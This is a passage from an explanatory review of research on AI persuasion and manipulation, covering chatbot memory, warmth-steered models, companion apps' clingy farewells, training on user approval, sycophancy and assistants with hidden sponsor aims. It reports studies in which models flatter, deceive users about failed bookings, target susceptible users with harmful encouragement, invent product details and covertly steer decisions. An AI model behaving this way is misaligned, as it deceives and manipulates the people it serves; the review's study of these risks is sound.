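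The choice of outcome probably matters more. Many of the positive results are ratings of how appealing or persuasive a message seemed, which are an unreliable guide to its effect on opinions or behaviour. One participant in Wei and colleagues' study thought the chatbot's points were valid but did not change their mind. Ratings don't always favour tailoring, though. Most of the survey groups in El Fraihi and colleagues' study preferred the generic advert.

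Personalisation has also rarely been tested outside surveys and laboratories. Apart from El Fraihi and colleagues' adverts, the main test is a covert experiment on Reddit in which some comments were personalised. None of these experiments gave a model anything like the 12,800-word dossiers that Paleka and colleagues' agent compiled, or a memory of months of conversations with the same person. The British trials are good evidence that an opinion score, a short explanation and some demographic facts add little, but much weaker evidence about what a model could do with someone's private history.

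## Memory and long relationships with a chatbot

Most of the experiments described so far involved a single conversation. Outside the laboratory, many people use the same chatbot for months, and its software may keep notes on what they have told it. An operator could gain influence from these notes, which can hold far more about a person than a short survey. The operator could also gain influence from the relationship, if the person comes to trust the chatbot and miss it when it is gone. Researchers have studied both possibilities in trials lasting up to four weeks.

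### How a chatbot remembers

The notes reach the model as text. Typically, a model summarizes the transcript of each session, and the software places the summary in the system prompt before the next session. A stored profile works the same way, but its facts come from a form, the user's settings or another app. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) point out in *Personalized to Persuade* that ChatGPT and Claude both store information about their users and tailor replies to it.

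Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, built a memory version and a profile version of a chatbot for a trial at Google DeepMind. In the memory version, a model wrote down facts about the person and a neutral account of the conversation, then merged these with the summary of earlier days. The researchers told it to record fine detail, such as that someone has fond childhood memories of eating fondue, rather than just that they like fondue. In the profile version, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned a long questionnaire into plain descriptions, so that a score of four out of five for focus became "often stays on task". The researchers instructed the chatbot to use these details without revealing that it had them. For example, it might suggest the library as a quiet place to study without mentioning that the user likes quiet places.

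An operator could also record what has worked on someone and use it again. *MERIT* (2026) describes a research system for persuading the same person over several years. The system stores past sessions, the person's current trust and receptiveness, the strategies that succeeded or failed, and the concessions made. This uses memory more directly than anything in the British trials, where personal data added less than half a point, but the design alone is not evidence that the system affects real people.

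A long relationship might increase a chatbot's influence even if its notes about the user are useless. *Empathetic responses by AI legal assistants and user over-disclosure* argues that an attentive partner draws out personal information beyond the task, and that people who feel closer to an assistant may be more comfortable sharing it. People may also give more weight to advice from a source they trust, and may become attached, so that they want to keep up the contact and are distressed to lose it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) argues that bonds with companion apps may be closer than those with television characters or brands, because the app is always available, answers at once and seems to care.

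### Five days with and without memory

Akbulut and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot about relationships with other people, in conversations of 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. Topics included what they valued in a relationship and planning a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned a third of participants to a chatbot with no memory, a third to one with summaries of earlier conversations, and a third to one with a profile from the intake survey. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 finished all five, and the analysis covers 992.

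The table lists changes seen with repeated use separately from changes caused by memory or the profile. "None" means that any difference could be due to chance.

| Outcome | Change per session | Memory compared with no memory | Survey profile compared with no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot (seven-step scale) | +0.15 | None | None |
| Perceived competence | +0.14 | None | None |
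| Perceived usefulness | +0.14 | None | None |
| How intimate the chat felt (1–7) | +0.11 | None | None |
| Personal disclosures counted in the chats | +0.16 | Rose by a further 0.10 per session | None |
| Willingness to act on the advice (1–7) | +0.08 | 0.34 lower after the first session | 0.39 lower after the first session |

Over the five days, closeness therefore rose by about 0.6 of a step whether or not the chatbot remembered anything. The group averages were almost identical, at 4.16 without memory, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the profile. Participants noticed the personalisation, rating both personalised chatbots almost a point higher on a seven-point scale for seeming to know them, but it didn't make them feel closer.

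It is uncertain whether repeated use caused the changes seen in the trial, because everyone used a chatbot every day and there was no comparison group without one. The topic also changed daily, which could explain some of the changes, since people may be more willing to act on advice about an upcoming conversation than on advice about their values.

Personalisation had no detectable effect on many other outcomes, including how much people regretted sharing information, how creepy or likeable they found the chatbot, how appropriate they found its replies, how comfortable they were asking it for advice, and how able they felt to solve their own problems. The trial had about 330 people per group, so it could have missed small effects.

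The clearest difference was that people were initially less willing to act on advice from the personalised chatbots. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know someone too early. The wording of the chatbot's instructions is a better explanation, at least for the memory group, because on the first day the memory chatbot had nothing to remember and differed from the ordinary one only in its instructions. The profile group later became more willing to act on advice, and the estimates imply that about half of its gap had closed by the fifth day.

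Memory may have led people to disclose more. Personal disclosures averaged 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the group without memory, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Disclosures also grew faster with memory, but Akbulut and colleagues did not correct that result for the number of tests they ran. The disclosure counts were not among the preregistered outcomes. People in the memory group did not report sharing more, so they may not have noticed.

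After the trial, people whose chatbot had neither memory nor a profile were about 0.6 points less comfortable asking a friend for advice than asking the chatbot, on a seven-point scale and after adjusting for their earlier answers. The gap between experts and the chatbot was similar in this group, but 0.30 points smaller in the profile group. Akbulut and colleagues think a chatbot that draws on a bank of survey data seems more like a machine and so is less likely to replace human advisers, but they did not test that explanation.

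The researchers also told the trial's chatbots not to escalate the emotional content of a conversation, which the model had sometimes done in a pilot, and not to guess at traits that people hadn't stated. A company that wanted to keep users talking might not give its chatbot these instructions.

### Models that seek a relationship

Features other than memory might also make a chatbot feel like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied one of these, the chatbot's manner, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They describe a relationship-seeking model as one that jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had personal experiences, confides in the user and shows an interest in the user's life.

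They could have asked for this behaviour in a prompt, but users can talk a prompted model out of its role. So they changed the model's internal calculations. As Llama 3.1 70B processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. At one layer, the researchers added a second list, called a steering vector:

*new numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector*

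The researchers trained the steering vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They left the model's weights unchanged and adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. The number λ sets how strongly the vector is applied, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (very warm). When simulated users demanded a change of manner, the steered model's score on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking moved by less than 0.25 points, while the scores of models given their manner by a prompt moved by about four.

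In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed their emotional lives or British politics, and whether the model had summaries of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again a month later. The results below compare the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0), in points on 0–100 scales.

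**Liking.** Over the month, people rated the warm models 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones, but no more helpful. The lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, because people tired of the warm models and came to like the cold ones more than they had at first.

**Attachment.** People who talked to warm models felt 10.3 points better understood and were 6.0 points sadder when each week's conversations ended. They also relied on the model 2.7 points more and were 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts. Sadness grew over the month in every group, mostly in the final week, while the feeling of being understood declined.

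**Wellbeing.** The warm models slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this benefit faded too. After a month they had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or on loneliness and social connection (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals rule out a substantial average benefit or harm in this population, though a few vulnerable people could still have been harmed. Discussing emotions rather than politics left people with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations.

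People who had used warm models said they were 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, but a single session had no such effect a month later. At the end, participants could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their model, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month as after one session, which implies a rate of roughly 28% after one session. However, the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials, so longer use may not explain the difference. On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to warm models than to cold ones.

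The moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) had the largest effects on engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship, while the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues put the median model released in 2025 at about 0.28. Warmer versions were also more sycophantic, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of friendliness from those of readiness to agree.

Kirk and colleagues interpret fading enjoyment combined with growing attachment as an early sign of dependence. They classed 23% of participants as liking the model less over time but wanting it more, and estimate that warm models produced one extra such case for every 23 people. But they measured "wanting" by how sad participants were that the week's conversations were over, and this sadness rose mainly when participants were about to lose the model for good. It doesn't necessarily show dependence, because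 people can also be sad when a pleasant routine ends.

Memory again had little effect. People clearly noticed it, rating the model 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 without memory, but it had no detectable effect on liking or wellbeing. Memory shifted ratings of the model from tool towards friend by 3.0 points, compared with 14.5 for a warm manner. Warm models without memory also seemed considerably more personalised than cold ones, so a friendly manner may create much of the impression that the model knows the user.

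### When users try to leave

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an artificial character, earn money from subscriptions, purchases and adverts, so their owners gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when users say goodbye. In three earlier sets of conversations, between 11% and 23% included a goodbye.

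The team tested six popular apps 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether the reply was manipulative. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, had none, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The audit doesn't show whether the apps' owners intended this. On several apps, users create many of the characters, and a model playing a jealous lover may write a clingy farewell without any instruction to keep people online.

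Next, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people only read such an exchange and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
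|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something the user would miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Refusing to let the user go | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The best-known result, that manipulative farewells increase engagement up to 14 times, applies only to the number of messages, which was almost zero to begin with. The largest increase in time spent was about sixfold, or 82 seconds. The researchers had also told participants when to say goodbye, so many may not have been in a hurry to leave. Among those who replied and whose chats the researchers examined, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

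Hinting at something to miss ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") kept people chatting by making them curious. The other manipulative replies led people to write more partly because they were angry, and many answered out of politeness. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. The hint was also the only manipulative reply that did not increase any of the risks to the company that De Freitas and colleagues measured, including people's intention to quit and their view that the company should be liable. A company that looked only at time spent and complaints would have good reason to keep using it.

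De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these tactics work better on people who know the companion better, as they should if they depend on attachment. In the study, 1,160 people chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, and the hint kept both groups in the conversation equally long. This shows that the tactic can work without attachment, but 15 minutes is too short to form much of a relationship, so months of contact might still make a difference.

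### Whether attachment makes people easier to influence

These studies show that people can become attached to a chatbot within a month and that a well-timed message can keep someone in a conversation longer, but none of them shows that attached users are easier to persuade about unrelated beliefs or purchases.

The DeepMind trial comes closest to testing influence on an unrelated task. On the last day, participants listed uses for a paperclip and were promised a bonus for each valid one. They could copy suggestions from an AI assistant, but ten of its 20 suggestions were supposedly impossible, such as slicing bread. People who had used the chatbot with memory accepted 0.12 more of the impossible suggestions than people without memory, with an interval from about −0.3 to 0.5, and the result for the profile group was similar. The memory group did accept about 0.5 more of the plausible suggestions.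 The measure is rough, since one of the "impossible" uses, replacing a compass needle, is possible. More importantly, memory had not made participants feel closer to the chatbot, so the task could not show whether closeness makes people easier to influence.

Yazan and colleagues tested how warmth affects persuasion, but only in a single session. Their 407 participants read experts' advice on the budget for a fictional flood barrier, then talked to an assistant that argued against the advice. Greetings, praise and emojis made the assistant less persuasive, as did explanations tailored to the person's job or hobbies, but an assistant that used both was about as persuasive as the plain version. People who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded, but neither warmth nor tailoring worked by increasing trust. The results may not apply to a month of conversation, but they suggest that a friendlier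 chatbot is not necessarily more persuasive.

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), participants discussed a topic with two AI agents, one of which tried to persuade both the participant and the other agent. Participants' attitudes changed most when the discussion followed a short icebreaker session and the second agent gave in. This is some evidence that rapport aids persuasion, but the interaction lasted minutes rather than weeks, and the change also depended on seeing another agent agree.

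The evidence about purchases is weaker still. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* proposes that when a virtual human feels socially present, people treat its product recommendations more like advice from someone they know. But the study examines only associations with what people say they would buy. People inclined to trust technology may both warm to a virtual human and like its recommendations, without one causing the other.

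A proper test would randomly give people a month with a warm or a cold model and then have that model argue for something they had never discussed. Some people in each group would hear no argument, so that the extra influence could be calculated as:

*extra influence = (warm model's effect with argument − without) − (cold model's effect with argument − without)*

Other participants would hear the same argument from an unfamiliar model, to separate the effect of attachment from the effect of how the warm model argues. Kirk and colleagues have already collected some of the necessary data. Each week, their participants discussed moral dilemmas with the model and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers preregistered an analysis of how much the model influenced participants, but left the results for a separate paper.

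## Rewarding models for approval, engagement or sales

De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the makers of companion apps intended the apps' clingy farewells. Training can make a model manipulative even when its developers, unlike the researchers in the British trials, were not aiming for persuasion. Developers often finish training a model with reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's replies and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the score depends on whether users click a thumbs-up, keep chatting or buy something, training reinforces whatever gets them to do so, including flattery and deception where they work.

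### When approval and benefit come apart

Suppose a model receives some text *x* from and about a user, such as a question and a few stored notes, and writes a reply *a*. Training on user feedback pushes the model towards replies that maximise the average of *F(x, a)*, the approval that users give. A developer who wants to help users would maximise the average of *B(x, a)*, the approval they would give if they knew all the facts and had seen the consequences. The two differ by an error, *E*:

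*F(x, a) = B(x, a) + E(x, a)*

Training can raise *F* by making replies more useful or by increasing the error. The error is large when people can't see what the model did, enjoy hearing that they are right, or rate a reply before it has done any harm.

In an invented example, 98% of users resist flattery and 2% are susceptible to it. Resistant users give a thumbs-up to 70% of honest replies and 40% of flattering ones. Susceptible users give a thumbs-up to 40% of honest replies and 90% of flattering ones. With hindsight, both groups would approve of 70% of the honest replies and 10% of the flattering ones.

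| What the model does | Thumbs-up received | Approval with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| Flatters everyone | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Flatters only susceptible users | 70.4% | 68.8% |

A model gets the most approval by flattering only the users who are susceptible to flattery. A company tracking average satisfaction would see it rise by one point and might conclude that the model had improved.

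Flattering a user can earn the model more approval even when it isn't certain that the user is susceptible. If *q* is the chance that the user is susceptible, flattery earns more approval on average when 0.5*q* is greater than 0.3(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 37.5%. If only 2% of users are susceptible, a clue has to be about 29 times as common among them as among other users to raise *q* to 37.5%. A single message may not contain such a clue, but a profile or months of stored conversations might.

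### Simulated users who can be misled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave the first detailed demonstration of this kind of targeting. They used Llama 3 8B, a small open model with ordinary safety training. In each round, it had one- or two-turn conversations with users simulated by other models, which also rated its replies. They then trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations and repeated the process. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, needs only individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which companies can collect from users for free.

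The researchers designed some users to reward encouragement to take drugs or steal, and others to reward agreement with their politics. A third group asked for help with a booking, could not see that it had failed, and gave poor ratings when the model mentioned an error. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, endorsing extreme political views and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model left out the risks. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights developed similar behaviour.

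A model trained to please people who reward harmful answers can be expected to give such answers. More importantly, when only 2% of users in therapy-style conversations rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and almost everyone else appropriate advice. The targeted users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also targeted them when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

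Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy-style conversations but improved the model's scores on public safety tests. In the other, they had GPT-4o-mini discard conversations with harmful replies before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

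Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed much of the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on these tests. They mostly measure average behaviour, so they can easily miss a model that behaves badly with only a few people.

Related research with human raters, which Williams and colleagues summarise, found that training on their ratings can make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

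### Sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded models for winning over an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Their instructions told them to remain truthful. The model wrote two versions of each text, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, who each explained their thoughts and chose a version. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

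The table shows the results for text feedback, which won over the audience slightly better on average. A 50% win rate would mean the trained model did no better than the original. "Deceptive" means GPT-4o, used as a judge, found misrepresentation in a sales pitch or disinformation in a campaign statement or post.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
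|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also rose by two to three percentage points, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts rose by less than half a point.

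These results are weaker than they look from the study's best-known figures. The 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, while Llama's posts became more accurate. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% gain is a win rate of 56.3% in direct comparisons, not a 6.3% increase in the amount sold. The 14.0% rise is about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the judge three times, and in two of the runs the rate of deception was the same before and after training.

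The experiment does not show that deception won over the audience. One trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description did not mention silicone. Buyers may like specific details, and a model trained to supply more of them may invent some. In the British persuasion trials, too, false claims seemed to be a by-product of supplying more facts.

El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described by age, income and other demographic details instead of short biographies. The trained models again beat the originals. On average across both models and both methods, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populism by 19%, relative to their starting levels, while disinformation in campaign statements did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The side effects of training therefore depend partly on the audience.

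### What simulated users cannot show

Williams and colleagues built the susceptibility into their simulated users, so their experiment can't measure how many real people would reward harmful replies, or how easily a model could recognise them. They think it plausible that a small minority would. They also acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic, because users who chose the harmful action always had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards.

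In El and Zou's sales task, people shared the simulated preference for the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But they only chose between descriptions. A buyer who finds that the watch case isn't silicone may return it and leave a bad review, which would lower the reward for inventing details. El and Zou did not test their election or social media messages on people.

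A simulated user also exists only within the conversation, so it can't relapse after bad advice, consult a friend or gradually stop trusting the chatbot. The experiments therefore show that training can produce manipulation when the feedback rewards it, but not how often feedback from real users does.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The clearest case in a real product is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

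OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the positive user data.

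Much as in the invented example, the measure of approval improved while the advice got worse. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company hasn't published a comparison of versions with and without the new reward, so the reward's contribution is unknown.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Models can be sycophantic without any reward from users. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models after each stage of training. On average across the nine comparisons, the models were about as sycophantic after learning to imitate example answers as at the end of training. The next stage, in which they learned from pairs of better and worse answers, increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage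 points.

This is good evidence that preference training does not cause all sycophancy. It is less informative about OpenAI's update, because none of the three models was trained with a reward based on feedback from a product's own users. Example answers can also come from existing chatbots, so a new model could pick up habits that an older one learned from human approval.

Human raters favour agreement, but only weakly overall. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human choices between answers. In the set with the strongest preference for agreement, raters chose the more validating answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%. Much of this preference was harmless, because the user was right.

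The exceptions matter more for manipulation. On Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, users who had made an invalid claim about morals or a relationship favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 percentage points. In another dataset, designed to capture diverse values, raters favoured the less validating answer by 2.3 points. Whether approval rewards flattery therefore depends on who rates the answers and what they asked.

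In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The questions were designed to tempt models into agreeing, so the increase in everyday use is probably smaller. Still, a profile that adds little to a model's ability to change a user's mind may make the model noticeably more willing to agree with that user.

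### What sycophantic advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 disputes in which members of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the endorsing model felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and rated themselves 0.61 points more likely to use it again. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologised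 or admitted fault after talking to the endorsing model, compared with 75% after talking to the critical one.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a group that received neutral advice or a group that received no advice. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), about 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes. The chatbots were sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations they raised supported the person's leaning. Yet they narrowed the gap between the average choices of people with opposite leanings by about a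 fifth (0.22 standard deviations). Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to useful information that the chatbots provided despite their slant.

A more sycophantic version, in which 77% of the considerations were supportive, removed nearly all of this benefit. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations wider than with the ordinary chatbot, but no wider than with no chatbot. Both studies found that sycophancy pushes people towards what they already think. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that an ordinary chatbot can leave people less entrenched than they would be without one, at least on decisions like these.

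They also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which were in use in September 2026. Every model raised more supporting considerations than opposing ones, but sycophancy had shown no clear trend since 2024. These scores depend on the test used. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one sycophancy benchmark, describes earlier work in which phrasing a user's view as a question instead of a statement substantially changed the results.

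Users do not always prefer more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version of a model slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the endorsing model, but they were comparing it with one that told them they were wrong. Both results would fit if people like about as much agreement as current chatbots give. That preference may limit how sycophantic a model trained on approval becomes with the average user, but it would not protect a susceptible minority from a model that can recognise them.

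## Assistants that serve a hidden aim

An assistant has a hidden aim if it appears to help the user while following instructions to serve someone else. Training on users' approval can make a model manipulative without anyone intending it, but an operator can also ask for manipulation directly in the system prompt, which users normally never see. Someone who asks a shop's assistant about fitness trackers therefore can't tell whether the shop told it to find the best one for the money or to push the one with the highest profit margin.

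The slant can also come from other parts of the system. A writing tool can suggest sentences that all lean one way, and an outsider can plant misleading documents where an assistant searches. *The Illusion of Choice* combined planted documents with a system prompt telling the assistant to reframe what it found. In the worst cases, people who relied on this assistant made correct decisions 50 percentage points less often than people with a neutral one, and the accuracy of AI agents deciding on someone's behalf fell by 28 points. The study doesn't show how much effect the instructions would have without the documents.

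Advertising gives companies a motive to build assistants that serve a hidden aim. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended adverts to its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes a way to advertise without a hidden aim, which is to leave the answer unchanged and attach the advert as a separate item. The aim is hidden when the sponsor's interest shapes the answer itself. In an earlier test that *Just Ask for a Table* describes, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently nudged them to.

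### The aim and the tactics

A hidden aim and a set of manipulative tactics can be added to an assistant separately. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested these additions one at a time with 233 participants and three assistants built on GPT-4o. Each participant worked through three imaginary problems, either about purchases, such as choosing a weight-loss medication, or about emotional difficulties, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Every problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that didn't exist, or a subscription whose fees would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated the options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

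The neutral assistant was told to benefit the user. The second was told it would earn 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two harmful options and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

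| Assistant | Purchases | Emotional difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two purchase figures, but the effect sizes in its results match the figures in the table.)

The hidden aim added about 33 points for purchases and 30 for emotional difficulties. The list of tactics had no detectable further effect on either, and both estimates were slightly below zero. With only about 40 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a gain or loss of ten points. The assistant with the list changed the ratings somewhat more for purchases and somewhat less for emotional difficulties than the one without it.

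The second assistant may still have used tactics. It was instructed to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities, and it had the results of the user's personality test. GPT-4o presumably knew about flattery and urgency already, so the third assistant's list of tactics may have added little. The list may even have made the manipulation easier to notice. Without being asked, 28.9% of participants who discussed purchases with the third assistant mentioned signs of ulterior motives, compared with 13.2% for the second and none for the neutral one. Large majorities still found each manipulative assistant helpful.

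People were making hypothetical decisions about somebody else's invented needs, so they had little reason to check the advice. The effects would probably be smaller for shoppers spending their own money.

### How often a model manipulates, and how well it works

Google DeepMind, which also ran the five-day memory trial, ran a much larger test in which participants appeared to have something to lose from their decisions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants gave their view of a policy, split an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. They then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side, or read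 cards that argued for one side.

Afterwards, participants could act on their view. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the United States). In the finance studies, they could stake an extra bonus on their investment plan, and in the health studies, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were invented, but participants learned this only at the end.

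Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two measures of manipulation. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, which matters because manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. Efficacy is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. To see whether the two are related, the researchers told the model in one condition to pursue its goal without inventing information or deceiving anyone. In the other, they told it to use particular tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, blaming an out-group, false promises, and making people doubt their own perceptions.

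In the policy conversations, a judge model found at least one tactic in 8.8% of replies under the first set of instructions and 30.3% under the second. The table shows how people responded, in percentages calculated from the study's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and told to use tactics |
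|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy studies, manipulative tactics were more than three times as common with the instruction to manipulate, but the instruction had no reliable effect on people's beliefs. In finance, it raised the share of people who became more committed to a side they already favoured from 42% to 49%, but didn't reliably change the other outcomes. In health, it raised the share who changed sides by 14 percentage points, well beyond what chance would explain, and also strengthened existing preferences. It had no reliable effect on behaviour in any of the three areas.

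Tactics and influence did not rise together in the policy studies, but they may have in health. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows how often the model used them in health, where telling it to manipulate changed beliefs the most. Only the instructions that didn't tell the model to manipulate banned deception, so some of the gain in health could come from lifting that ban rather than from the tactics.

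Individual policy conversations don't settle the matter either, because they show only correlations. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. But a model may turn to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look useless even if it helped. The counts of these tactics are also uncertain, because the judge agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of examples chosen to be difficult.

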